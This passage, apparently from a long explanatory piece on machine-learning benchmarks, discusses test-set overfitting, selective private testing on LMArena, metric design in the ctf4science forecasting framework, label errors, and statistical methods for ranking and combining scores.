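Kaggle's contests usually provide such items, because the organisers split one test set at random into public and private parts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared scores instead of ranks because many teams finish so close together that chance alone can reorder them.

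They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as it was lower. One of the busiest contests, on predicting which insurance policy a customer would buy, had 24,532 submissions. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was only about one point higher than the private score.

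Some overfitting occurred. Large differences between public and private scores were more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. But with tens of thousands of test items, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and most of the differences were too small to matter.

Five of the 34 contests had much larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One contest had only 90 public test items, so a single lucky answer added more than a percentage point. Another used brain recordings from just seven people. In a third, organisers cut long recordings from a robot into short pieces and divided them between the public and private parts, but not truly at random. Based on these contests, Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

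Kaggle's rules may also make competitors unusually careful not to overfit to the public leaderboard, because they know that the private score decides the prize. Researchers who publish scores on a benchmark with no private part have less reason to avoid overfitting to it.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, offers a test of that situation. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but published only 10,000, possibly because the full set was slow to use on 1990s computers. The other 50,000 were lost. For the next 25 years, researchers reported results on the same 10,000 images, whose labels were public.

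Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the missing digits. The published description of how the creators had processed the images was incomplete, so Yadav and Bottou wrote their own version of the processing, compared its output with the known training images, and corrected it until the two matched almost exactly. They then tested a range of methods on the recovered digits.

| Method | Error on the 10,000 published digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
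|---|---|---|
| Nearest match (vote of three) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did worse on the lost digits, but only by a fraction of a percentage point, and the ranking barely changed. The relative increase could still be large, as with the best model, whose error rose by a third. Overfitting may not explain the whole increase. The nearest-match method has very little to tune, yet its error rose by about as much as LeNet-5's, which suggests that the lost digits are slightly harder. Half of the published test digits also came from only 48 people, whose writing was unusually clean.

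Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings stay reliable through more repeated testing than scores do. When two models take the same test, only the items on which they disagree affect which one wins. Suppose model 1 makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 items and model 2 makes 170, with 40 items that only model 1 gets wrong and 10 that only model 2 gets wrong. That split is so unlikely to be luck that we could conclude with 95% confidence that model 2 is better, even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after 50 experiments, the margin of error on model 1's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point either way, too wide to separate it from model 2's 1.7%.

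This calculation assumes that researchers plan the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't protect against the majority-vote attack, where the sheet that scores 56% does beat the others on those 10,000 items.

Miller (2022) got a similar result for text in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy use.

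### Why overfitting stayed small

Researchers may be following something like the Ladder without knowing it. If they keep a new idea only when it clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about individual test items. Blum and Hardt suggested this explanation, and Recht and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the ImageNet result. The explanation doesn't apply when researchers keep tiny improvements, or when software tries thousands of settings and keeps whichever scores highest.

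Real models also produce a far narrower range of answers than a competitor could write at random, because a model has to learn from the training data and do well on it before anyone tests it. Few models that meet these requirements fit the test set much better than new data. This protection doesn't apply when a competitor submits answers that no model produced.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Miller proves that this similarity reduces overfitting, and some arithmetic shows why. Two random answer sheets disagree on about 5,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and their scores typically differ by about 71 questions by chance. If two equally good models disagree on only 200 questions, their scores typically differ by about 14. A team that picks the best of many similar models therefore gains much less from luck than one that picks the best of many random sheets. A field that suddenly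 adopted very different kinds of models would lose some of this protection.

There is no decisive evidence for any of these explanations, and Recht and colleagues say their data offer little reason to prefer one to another. All of them depend on the test set being large enough. With 100 items, a few lucky answers can decide a ranking even if no one misuses the test set.

### Baidu's extra submissions

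The ImageNet challenge allowed each team two submissions a week to its test server. In June 2015, ImageNet's organisers (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. Over five days in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

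The organisers described two advantages. The team could test many nearly identical models and report whichever scored best by chance, and it could use the test data to decide which ideas to pursue. The first advantage was probably small. The test set had 100,000 images, so picking the best of 200 equally good models with an error rate near 5% would lower the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points, or less if the models made similar mistakes. That could still matter between close rivals. The second advantage is hard to estimate because it depends on what the team learned and changed.

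The organisers said the team's results might not be comparable with anyone else's, and asked the team not to submit for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for exceeding the limit and called it a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu dismissed him after an internal inquiry, and that he then denied breaking any rules.

### Private tests on LMArena

LMArena runs a popular leaderboard for chatbots, called Chatbot Arena in 2025. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena computes each model's score from these votes. Developers can't memorise the test because new requests arrive all the time. But a developer that tests many versions of a model can still pick one that scored well by chance.

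Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they chose. From January to March 2025, they counted ten private versions from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard.

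Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best score will on average be too high by

$$c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which means that $\sigma$ was about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high.

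LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard its lower scores benefits from ordinary noise.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how widely the versions' scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. If scores follow a bell curve, the simulation's 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while LMArena's 11-point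 estimate implies about 5.

Some of the variation in scores reflects real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argued that it is good to help developers find their best version, and that only a better model can produce a lasting gain. But a developer that tests many versions has an advantage over one that submits only one, even if their methods are equally good. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

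Private tests also gave developers more of the visitors' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying shares of leaderboard data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar requests. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, judges the answers on ArenaHard. The experiment shows that training on such requests can greatly improve results on similar ones, but it did not measure how many points this would add on the leaderboard.

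Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The selection effect doesn't bias new votes, but if the old votes still count, the new ones only reduce the overall bias. An 11-point bias from 3,000 old votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. Counting only the votes cast after a developer has chosen which version to release would remove the bias entirely, as Kaggle's private scores do.

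## Choosing the task, the reference answers and the metric

An organiser who keeps the test set secret and limits submissions can still publish a misleading ranking. The organiser also has to decide what competitors should predict, which answers count as correct and how to score predictions that differ from them, and each decision can change who wins. These choices are unusually easy to inspect in ctf4science, a framework for predicting physical systems that Wyder and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They published every score, and researchers have since used the framework to run contests and extended it to earthquakes and nuclear reactors.

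### Two chaotic systems

The framework started with two systems that researchers often use to test new methods. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the first in 1963 as a much simplified model of moving air. It has three changing quantities:

$$\dot{x} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(r-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-bz.$$

A dot means the rate of change. With $\sigma=10$, $b=8/3$ and $r=28$, the values circle one of two centres and switch between them at irregular times. The second system, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, describes ripples along a line, such as the edge of a flame. The data give the ripples' height at 1,024 points, so each moment has 1,024 numbers instead of three.

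Both systems are chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting states soon develop differently. In the Lorenz system, a small error typically grows about 2.5-fold over 20 of the framework's time steps. A test forecast covers 1,000 steps, long enough for even a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place to ruin it. Even someone who knew the exact equations would fail to match the reference answers at the end of the test, so the organisers used one metric for the first part of a forecast and another for the last part.

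### The twelve scores

Each method gets twelve scores per system, which cover different kinds of training data:

| Training data | Remove the noise | Short-term forecast | Long-term forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean steps | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10,000 steps with medium noise | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 10,000 steps with high noise | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 100 clean steps | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 100 noisy steps | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Three other parameter values, with the new one between them | | ✓ | |
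| Three other parameter values, with the new one outside their range | | ✓ | |

In the last two tasks, the method also sees 100 steps from the system with the new parameter value and has to continue them.

For short-term forecasts and noise removal, the score is

$$E = 100\left(1 - \frac{\lVert \text{truth} - \text{prediction} \rVert}{\lVert \text{truth} \rVert}\right).$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the true values are 3 and 4, so the denominator is 5. A prediction of 3 and 3 has an error of 1 and scores 80. A prediction of 0 and 0 has an error of 5, which equals the denominator, so it scores 0. Predicting all zeros scores 0 whatever the true values are.

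The framework scores long-term forecasts by their statistics. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, it compares the forecast's mix of long and short ripples with the true mix, and an all-zero forecast again scores 0. For the Lorenz system, it sorts the last few hundred values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ into 41 bins each and compares the histograms with the true ones.

Predicting zero does much worse on the histograms. It puts every value in one bin, and if a share $f$ of the true values falls in that bin, the score is $-100 + 200f$. The published score for the first long-term task is −93.3, so about 3% of the true values were in that bin. Predicting zero averages −39 over all twelve Lorenz tasks.

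### What counts as a good score

A score of 0 can be hard to reach when the data average about zero, as ripples and earthquake waves do. Suppose a method predicts waves of the right size and shape, but their timing is so far off that they are uncorrelated with the real ones. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of both waves, twice the error from predicting zero everywhere. The relative error is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the score is −41. A forecast with waves of the right size scores above zero only if its correlation with the truth exceeds 0.5. A method that predicts values close to zero can therefore outscore one that has learned the size and shape of the waves.

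The short-term scores on Lorenz have the opposite problem. The quantity $z$ is always positive once the system has settled into its usual pattern, so a forecast that repeats the average of the training data scores 51.7 on the first task. Three of the thirteen methods that Wyder and colleagues tested on Lorenz scored between 50 and 53 on that task. Readers who took 0 as the baseline would think these methods had learned half of the problem, though they did about as well as a constant forecast.

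Wyder and colleagues say that predicting the average becomes the rational choice once chaos makes an exact forecast impossible. That is true for squared error, but their long-term metric gives the average a score of −91. Neither metric suits everyone, because an engineer who wants the smallest expected error at a distant moment would prefer the average, while a climate scientist who wants realistic variation would prefer the histograms.

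### Failures that count as −100

The framework raises any score below −100 to −100, so one forecast that runs off to infinity can't ruin a method's average by itself. A method that can't produce an answer for a task also gets −100. If a method scores 50 on ten tasks and can't attempt the other two, its average is

$$\frac{10 \times 50 + 2 \times (-100)}{12} = 25.$$

The method could have raised its average to 41.7 by submitting zeros for the missing tasks, which would usually have scored 0. The rule makes sense for someone who needs one method for every situation, but 25 is a poor summary for anyone who needs only the ten tasks, because the method scored 50 on all of them.

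### The first rankings

An LSTM, a neural network that reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running memory, won on Lorenz with an average score of 64.5. DeepONet, another neural network, came second with 57.8, and reservoir computing came third with 54.9. A reservoir computer feeds the data through a large, fixed random network and trains only the final layer.

Scores were much lower on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky. Reservoir computing led with 18.9, followed by the LSTM with 15.6. Only five of the twelve methods did better than predicting zero, and the worst averaged −45.6.

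These averages combine very different results. With plenty of clean data, reservoir computing scored 99.97 on the short-term Kuramoto-Sivashinsky forecast and 88.8 on the long-term one. With 100 noisy steps, it scored −100 on both. The method was excellent at some tasks and useless at others, which its average of 18.9 doesn't show.

The same happened on Lorenz with PyKoopman, a program that tries to transform the data so that linear equations describe how they change. It had the best long-term score on clean data, 89.9, but averaged only 8.3 and came tenth. Its long-term scores were −91 with high noise and −94 with only 100 clean steps. Wyder and colleagues publish all twelve scores for this reason, and advise readers to choose a method by the tasks they care about.

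At least one entry in the Lorenz table is probably wrong. With 100 clean steps, SINDy, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, has the same scores to two decimal places as ODE-LSTM, a variant of the LSTM. The variation between repeated runs also matches to two decimal places, although SINDy shows no such variation on most other tasks. The two methods' averages over the four tasks with scarce data are identical too. Most likely, someone copied one method's results into the other's row, in which case SINDy's average of 19.2 is unreliable.

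### Whether the test sets were hidden

Wyder and colleagues describe their comparison as "based on a true hidden test set", but they produced the first rankings by running all the methods themselves, without a contest. They kept the test data out of the tuning. They also invited readers to install their software and score other methods on the same datasets. They planned a Kaggle contest but had not yet set a date.

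CTF for Science's data guide, *Datasets*, lists separate "official" versions of both systems that leave out the test data, which implies that the original versions included it. In their conference slides, Wyder and colleagues similarly promise a "truly withheld test-set" in connection with Kaggle. At its launch, then, ctf4science was a carefully organised benchmark, and it became a common task framework only when outsiders could submit predictions without having the answers.

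The organisers do not seem to have favoured their own work. J. Nathan Kutz, who leads the project, had helped develop SINDy, PyKoopman and a third method on the list. All three scored below zero on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky.

The first contest with withheld answers was AI-DEEDS's *Chaotic Systems Challenge*, which a workshop on energy systems ran on Kaggle from March to May 2026. It used the Lorenz system and offered $1,000 in prizes.

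### A forecast in random order

Two entrants in that contest published reports on how they raised their scores. *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge* (Lu, 2026) describes a system that reached 83.86 on the public leaderboard. The system used a different technique for each metric, because the contest scored only the first 20 steps of a short-term forecast and the last 500 steps of a long-term one.

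Lu noticed that the long-term metric ignores the order of the values. For three of the tasks, Lu produced the last 500 steps as follows:

1. Simulate the Lorenz equations many times to build a large library of values.
2. For each of $x$, $y$ and $z$, pick 500 values that match the library's distribution.
3. Shuffle each list separately and submit the result as a forecast.

The submitted rows have nearly the right histograms but don't describe any possible motion, because each value of $x$ appears beside an unrelated value of $y$ and each moment is unrelated to the next. Lu acknowledges this and calls it "an appropriate response to the objective".

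This trick added only about one point to the overall score, because Lu was already copying realistic stretches of simulated data into the same places. Other changes added more, such as replacing a neural network with a smoothing formula from 1964 on the noise-removal tasks, which added about two points. But the shuffled forecasts show that a good long-term score, such as PyKoopman's 89.9, proves little. The organisers could close this loophole by comparing the distribution of pairs of successive states, since shuffled rows would contain jumps that the real system never makes.

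The other report, *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark* (Li, 2026), shows that the two metrics can conflict. Li fitted the Lorenz equations to the clean training data and used them to forecast all 1,000 steps of the first task. This cut the overall score by about two points, to 77.42. When Li used the fitted equations for only the first 20 steps and kept the old forecast for the rest, the score rose slightly, to 79.58.

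Li then moved the first 20 steps further and further from the old forecast, checking the leaderboard each time. Moving them almost twice the distance given by the fitted equations scored best. This raised the score by 0.04 points, though the gain may be specific to these test answers. Li's final score was 79.63.

Both entrants also relied on knowing the equations. The contest was meant to test how well a method learns a system from data, but the organisers chose one of the most famous systems in the field, so competitors only had to estimate a few parameters. That is sensible for an engineer who knows the equations, but it is little evidence of how well a method would learn a system nobody understands. Wyder and colleagues plan to have future entrants declare what prior knowledge they use.

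### Earthquakes and a nuclear reactor

The extensions use systems that are harder to look up. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 methods on simulated earthquake waves at 2,048 points around the globe. Only the LSTM, which scored 13.2, and ODE-LSTM, which scored 5.7, did better than predicting zero. Six methods scored −100 on all twelve tasks, and the table doesn't show whether they made terrible forecasts or none at all.

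Yermakov and colleagues conclude that machine learning is far from being useful on difficult seismic data. The short-term metric may make the methods look worse than they are, because predicted waves that are out of step with the real ones score worse than a flat line. But the long-term metric doesn't depend on timing, and no method scored above 34 on it. The training sets were also small, which the organisers intend to change.

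On a second dataset, recorded along an undersea fibre-optic cable, PyKoopman came first with 12.7 and ODE-LSTM second with 11.6. According to the paper's text, the LSTM was in the top two on both datasets, but the LSTM's score in its table is −8.0 here, which is worse than predicting zero.

*CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) applied the twelve tasks to a simulated reactor that uses molten salt as fuel. It added a baseline that repeats the last value given to the method. Eleven of the 18 methods in the paper's table beat predicting zero, but only PyKoopman beat the new baseline.

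| Method | Lorenz | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Global earthquake waves | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64.5 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 50.1 |
| Reservoir computing | 54.9 | 18.9 | −14.8 | 57.2 |
| PyKoopman | 8.3 | −20.1 | −34.5 | 71.0 |
| Best simple baseline | −4.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 62.7 |

PyKoopman ranked near the bottom on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky but first on the reactor. Price and colleagues suggest that the reactor changes slowly and mostly in a few simple patterns, which suits methods like PyKoopman. A researcher who had tested PyKoopman only on the original two systems would probably have ruled it out.

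PyKoopman's win on the reactor also depends on which tasks are counted. It gained most of its advantage on the two noise-removal tasks, where repeating the last value works poorly. On the other ten tasks, all forecasts, repeating the last value averages 75.2 and PyKoopman 67.4. The best forecaster is Moirai-2, which its developers had already trained on many other time series. It averages 76.7 on these ten tasks but ranks seventh overall because it is given a score of −100 on both noise-removal tasks.

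The penalty for failure decided first place too. Reservoir computing averaged 88.7 on ten tasks and got −100 on the two with scarce, noisy data, for an overall average of 57.2. If it had scored 0 on those two, it would have averaged 73.9 and beaten PyKoopman. (The general problem of combining scores comes up again in the next section.)

The reactor is also the subject of a NeurIPS 2026 competition. According to CTF for Science, competitors must work out the state of the whole reactor core from a few sensors that measure only one quantity. The organisers planned to retest the best entries on a reactor with different, unseen parameter values and base the official ranking on the results. Fine adjustments like Li's to the public test answers would earn no credit in the retest.

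### Wrong labels

In ctf4science, the reference answers come from simulations or instruments. For photographs and text, they usually come from people, who make mistakes.

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for wrong labels in the test data of ten popular benchmarks. They used software to flag items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, then paid people to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten benchmarks, with at least 6% in the ImageNet images they checked and about 10% in a collection of quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the software did not flag.

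MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, had only 15 wrong labels among its 10,000 test images. If all 15 are wrong, a person who read every digit correctly would score 99.85%. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the best models at about 99.87%, so those models must agree with at least a couple of the wrong labels. Differences at the top of that leaderboard no longer show which model reads digits better.

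Wrong labels don't necessarily change a ranking. Random errors lower every model's score and shrink the differences between models, but the better model still tends to rank higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels hardly affected the ranking of 34 models over the whole test set.

On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels changed the ranking completely. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. The larger networks had probably learned to imitate the labellers' mistakes, since the training images had the same kinds of wrong labels. A test set with many such errors could therefore favour the model that copies them best, and adding more images from the same source would not help.

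### Pictures with several right answers

Some labels are correct but incomplete. A photograph of a desk might also show a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug, all of which are ImageNet categories, but it has only one label in the dataset. A prediction of "laptop" is marked wrong if the label is "desk". ImageNet also has separate categories for laptop and notebook computers, which even a careful person would struggle to tell apart.

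An ImageNet photo can show several objects but has only one label, so the ImageNet challenge used top-5 accuracy, which allows a model five guesses per image. A model that lists laptop, desk, mouse, mug and keyboard gets credit if the labeller chose any of them.

Top-5 accuracy needs no new labels, but it counts some real mistakes as correct. A model that ranks "basset hound" first for a photo of a beagle gets full credit if "beagle" is its fifth guess. The choice of metric can also change which model wins. Suppose model A's first guess is right for 75% of images and one of its top five is right for 94%, while model B's figures are 72% and 95%. B wins on top-5 accuracy, but A would be better in a product that shows users a single answer.

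A more accurate solution is to record every acceptable label. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues did this for the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally use to report results. They had several models suggest labels for each image and asked people which were right. A model's best guess then counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

Recent models had improved much less when scored against the new labels than against the original ones. Some of their apparent progress had come from getting better at guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet happened to use. The best models' predictions agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels were by then less accurate than the models they were used to score.

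### One label each, or several?

Organisers often pay three or more people to label each item and take the majority answer. With a fixed budget, this makes the test set smaller. In 2024 Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proved that, to find the better of two models on a yes-or-no task, it is best to collect one label per item and use as many items as possible.

For example, suppose model A is right on 94% of items and model B on 92%. They disagree on 10% of items, made up of 6% where A is right and 4% where B is right. Each labeller is right 80% of the time, and the organiser can afford 3,000 labels.

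With one label each for 3,000 items, the models disagree on about 300 items. A is right on 180 of these and B on 120. Because one label in five is wrong, A gets credit for about 168 and B for 132, a lead of 36. With three labels each for 1,000 items, the majority label is right about 90% of the time, but the models disagree on only 100 items and A's expected lead is 16.

| How the organiser spends 3,000 labels | A's expected lead | Typical variation from luck | Chance that A wins |
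|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each of 3,000 items | 36 | 17 | 98% |
| Three labels for each of 1,000 items | 16 | 10 | 94% |

Even if three labels always gave the right answer, A's expected lead on 1,000 items would be 20, and its chance of winning would still be about 98%. The extra items make up for all the labelling mistakes.

This result assumes that labelling is the only cost of adding new items. That is reasonable for photographs from the web, but not for medical scans of a rare disease. It also assumes that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes. If model B has learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, as the large ImageNet networks seem to have done, more labels of the same kind could make the wrong model more likely to win.

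Single labels also give a poor estimate of how accurate each model is. In the example, A would score about 76% and B about 75%, although they are right 94% and 92% of the time. A hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use would do better to pay for a smaller set of carefully checked answers.

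## Turning scores into a ranking

Team A's model got 900 of 1,000 test images right and team B's got 890, so the leaderboard lists A first. B might have come first on a different 1,000 images of the same kind. The referee has to work out how large a lead luck alone could produce and, if there are several tasks, how to combine their scores into one ranking.

### Is A really better than B?

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one test set to another. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, it is

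$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives about 0.95 percentage points for A and 0.99 for B. If the referee had tested the two models on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.99^2}$, or about 1.4 points. A's lead of one point is smaller than that, so it would be very weak evidence that A is better.

However, both models labelled the same images, which allows a sharper comparison. Suppose both were right on 880 images and both wrong on 90. Those 970 images can't show which model is better. Of the other 30, A alone was right on 20 and B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 30 images would be like a coin toss between them. McNemar's test divides the difference by its typical size under that assumption:

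$$z = \frac{20 - 10}{\sqrt{20 + 10}} \approx 1.8.$$

Researchers usually call a difference significant if this number is above 1.96, so A's result falls just short. An exact calculation shows that two equally good models would split 30 images at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

The same two scores could come with stronger or weaker evidence of a difference between A and B. If A alone had been right on 12 images and B alone on 2, the statistic would be 2.7. If those counts had been 60 and 50, it would be 0.95. Readers can't distinguish these cases using the leaderboard, so the referee, who has the answers to every item, should do the test.

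Pairing also needs much less data. If the models keep disagreeing at the same rate, a shared test set of about 2,350 images gives an 80% chance of a significant result, while separate test sets would need about 14,700 images for each model. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be 100 divided by the best model's error rate. For an error rate of 10%, that is 1,000 images, enough to measure A's error fairly well but too few to distinguish A from a rival one percentage point behind.

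### The winner's score is too high

Suppose 1,000 teams enter models that would each get 90% of new images right. Their scores on a 1,000-image test will vary around 90%, and the luckiest team will win. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate that the winning score will average 92.9%. Although each team's score is an unbiased estimate of its model's accuracy, the highest score tends to be too high because it was selected partly for luck. This happens even if every team submits only once, unlike the bias from private trials, which comes from one developer choosing among its own models.

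The bias shrinks with more data. The average winning score falls to 91.7% with 3,000 images and 91.0% with 10,000. Like overfitting, the bias is smaller when models make similar mistakes. If their mistakes are about as similar as those of leading ImageNet models, the average winning score with 3,000 images falls from 91.7% to 91.4%.

An inflated record can hide real progress. Suppose a newcomer to the 3,000-image contest has a true accuracy of 91.1%, better than everyone else's by a margin that researchers would normally call significant. The newcomer would match the average winning score only about 10% of the time.

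Møllersen and Holsbø also looked at a Kaggle obesity-prediction contest with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test items. The winner scored 91.16%, and the 95% interval around that score included the scores of 921 teams, though paired tests would probably separate some of them from the winner. Møllersen and Holsbø adjusted for the number of entrants and estimated the best model's true accuracy at 90.5%. Even that may be too high, because their rough method removed only about a quarter to a little over half of the bias in simulations.

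Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks for language models. For SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with 500 tasks, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the entries by their scores on this sample.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks.
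4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and scale the average down, because scores on 268 tasks vary more than scores on 500.

In February 2026 two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The estimated bias in their score was 0.9 points, though variations on the method gave 1.1 to 1.2. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven. It was largest on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

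To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners again on the other half. The average difference between the two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The correction deals only with luck in the choice of tasks, so it can't remove the advantage of a model that has seen the answers.

### Ties at the top of real contests

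Prizes can depend on tiny differences. In a Kaggle contest to detect wheat heads in photographs, the top three teams shared $15,000, and third place was 0.0001 ahead of fourth. Pavão points out that contest rules often include the sentence "this is a skill-based contest in which chance plays no role", partly because many countries regulate gambling.

Some organisers now check their rankings by drawing new test sets at random from the original items and ranking the entries again. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) did this for a contest on finding early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The winning team came first in 60% of the resampled test sets and the runner-up in 30%. On another common metric, the runner-up came first most often. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the resampled test sets and the third-placed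 entry in 26%.

A contest can also produce a clear winner on one task and none on another. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports on a contest with two tasks based on eye scans. On one task, the winner differed significantly from every other team under McNemar's test, although the order from third to ninth place remained uncertain. On the other, teams predicted how the disease would progress, and no two teams differed significantly.

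Other rankings are much more reliable. *CodeClash* (2025), which has language models compete at programming, found that resampling its tournaments preserved the order of 98% of pairs of models. *What Comes Next?* (2026) used 900 test items to compare 32 combinations of AI models that continue a story. Of the 496 possible pairs, 476 differed significantly, but only 17 of the 31 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard did. Readers could therefore trust the order of systems ranked far apart, but often not the order of neighbours.

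Testing every pair of 32 systems takes 496 comparisons. If all the systems were equally good, about 25 of these comparisons would still come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so statisticians require stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many.

### Combining several tasks

Many contests have several tasks, and the organiser has to combine the results. Suppose methods A and B compete on three tasks, each scored out of 100. A wins the first two narrowly, and B wins the third by a wider margin. Two much weaker methods, C and D, then enter. They do badly on the first two tasks but score between B and A on the third.

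| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four | Pairwise wins, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 6 of 9 |
| B | 87 | 77 | 70 | 78.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 7 of 9 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 66 | 58.7 | | 2.67 | 4 of 9 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 63 | 54.3 | | 3.67 | 1 of 9 |

A has a better mean rank than B until C and D enter. B then has the better mean rank, even though neither method's scores have changed. C and D push A from second place to fourth on the third task but don't lower B's rank on any task.

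A method's share of pairwise wins is the fraction of its comparisons with other methods, across all tasks, that it wins. When there are no ties, it gives the same order as mean rank, because a method's rank on a task is one more than the number of methods that beat it. It therefore has the same weakness as mean rank.

The mean score puts B first whether or not C and D take part, but it depends on how the organiser scales each task. B wins because its 10-point lead on task 3 outweighs A's 3-point lead on each of the others. If the organiser scored task 3 out of 50, B's lead there would shrink to 5 points and A would win overall. In ctf4science, the score of −100 for a missing answer can similarly decide first place.

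A few tasks can dominate the overall score in real benchmarks too. Researchers who test AI systems on Atari games often divide each score by a human player's, but on a few games the systems score many times higher than people, and those games dominate the mean. Many researchers therefore report the median instead. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on making software faster, a few tasks with poor results can largely determine the overall score.

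### Arrow's theorem

An organiser might hope to find a rule based on ranks that C and D couldn't upset. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a perfect rule of this kind is impossible for elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each task can meet all of these conditions:

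- It produces a ranking whatever the orders on the tasks are.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task decides the ranking of every pair regardless of the other tasks.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, so that adding other models can't change it.

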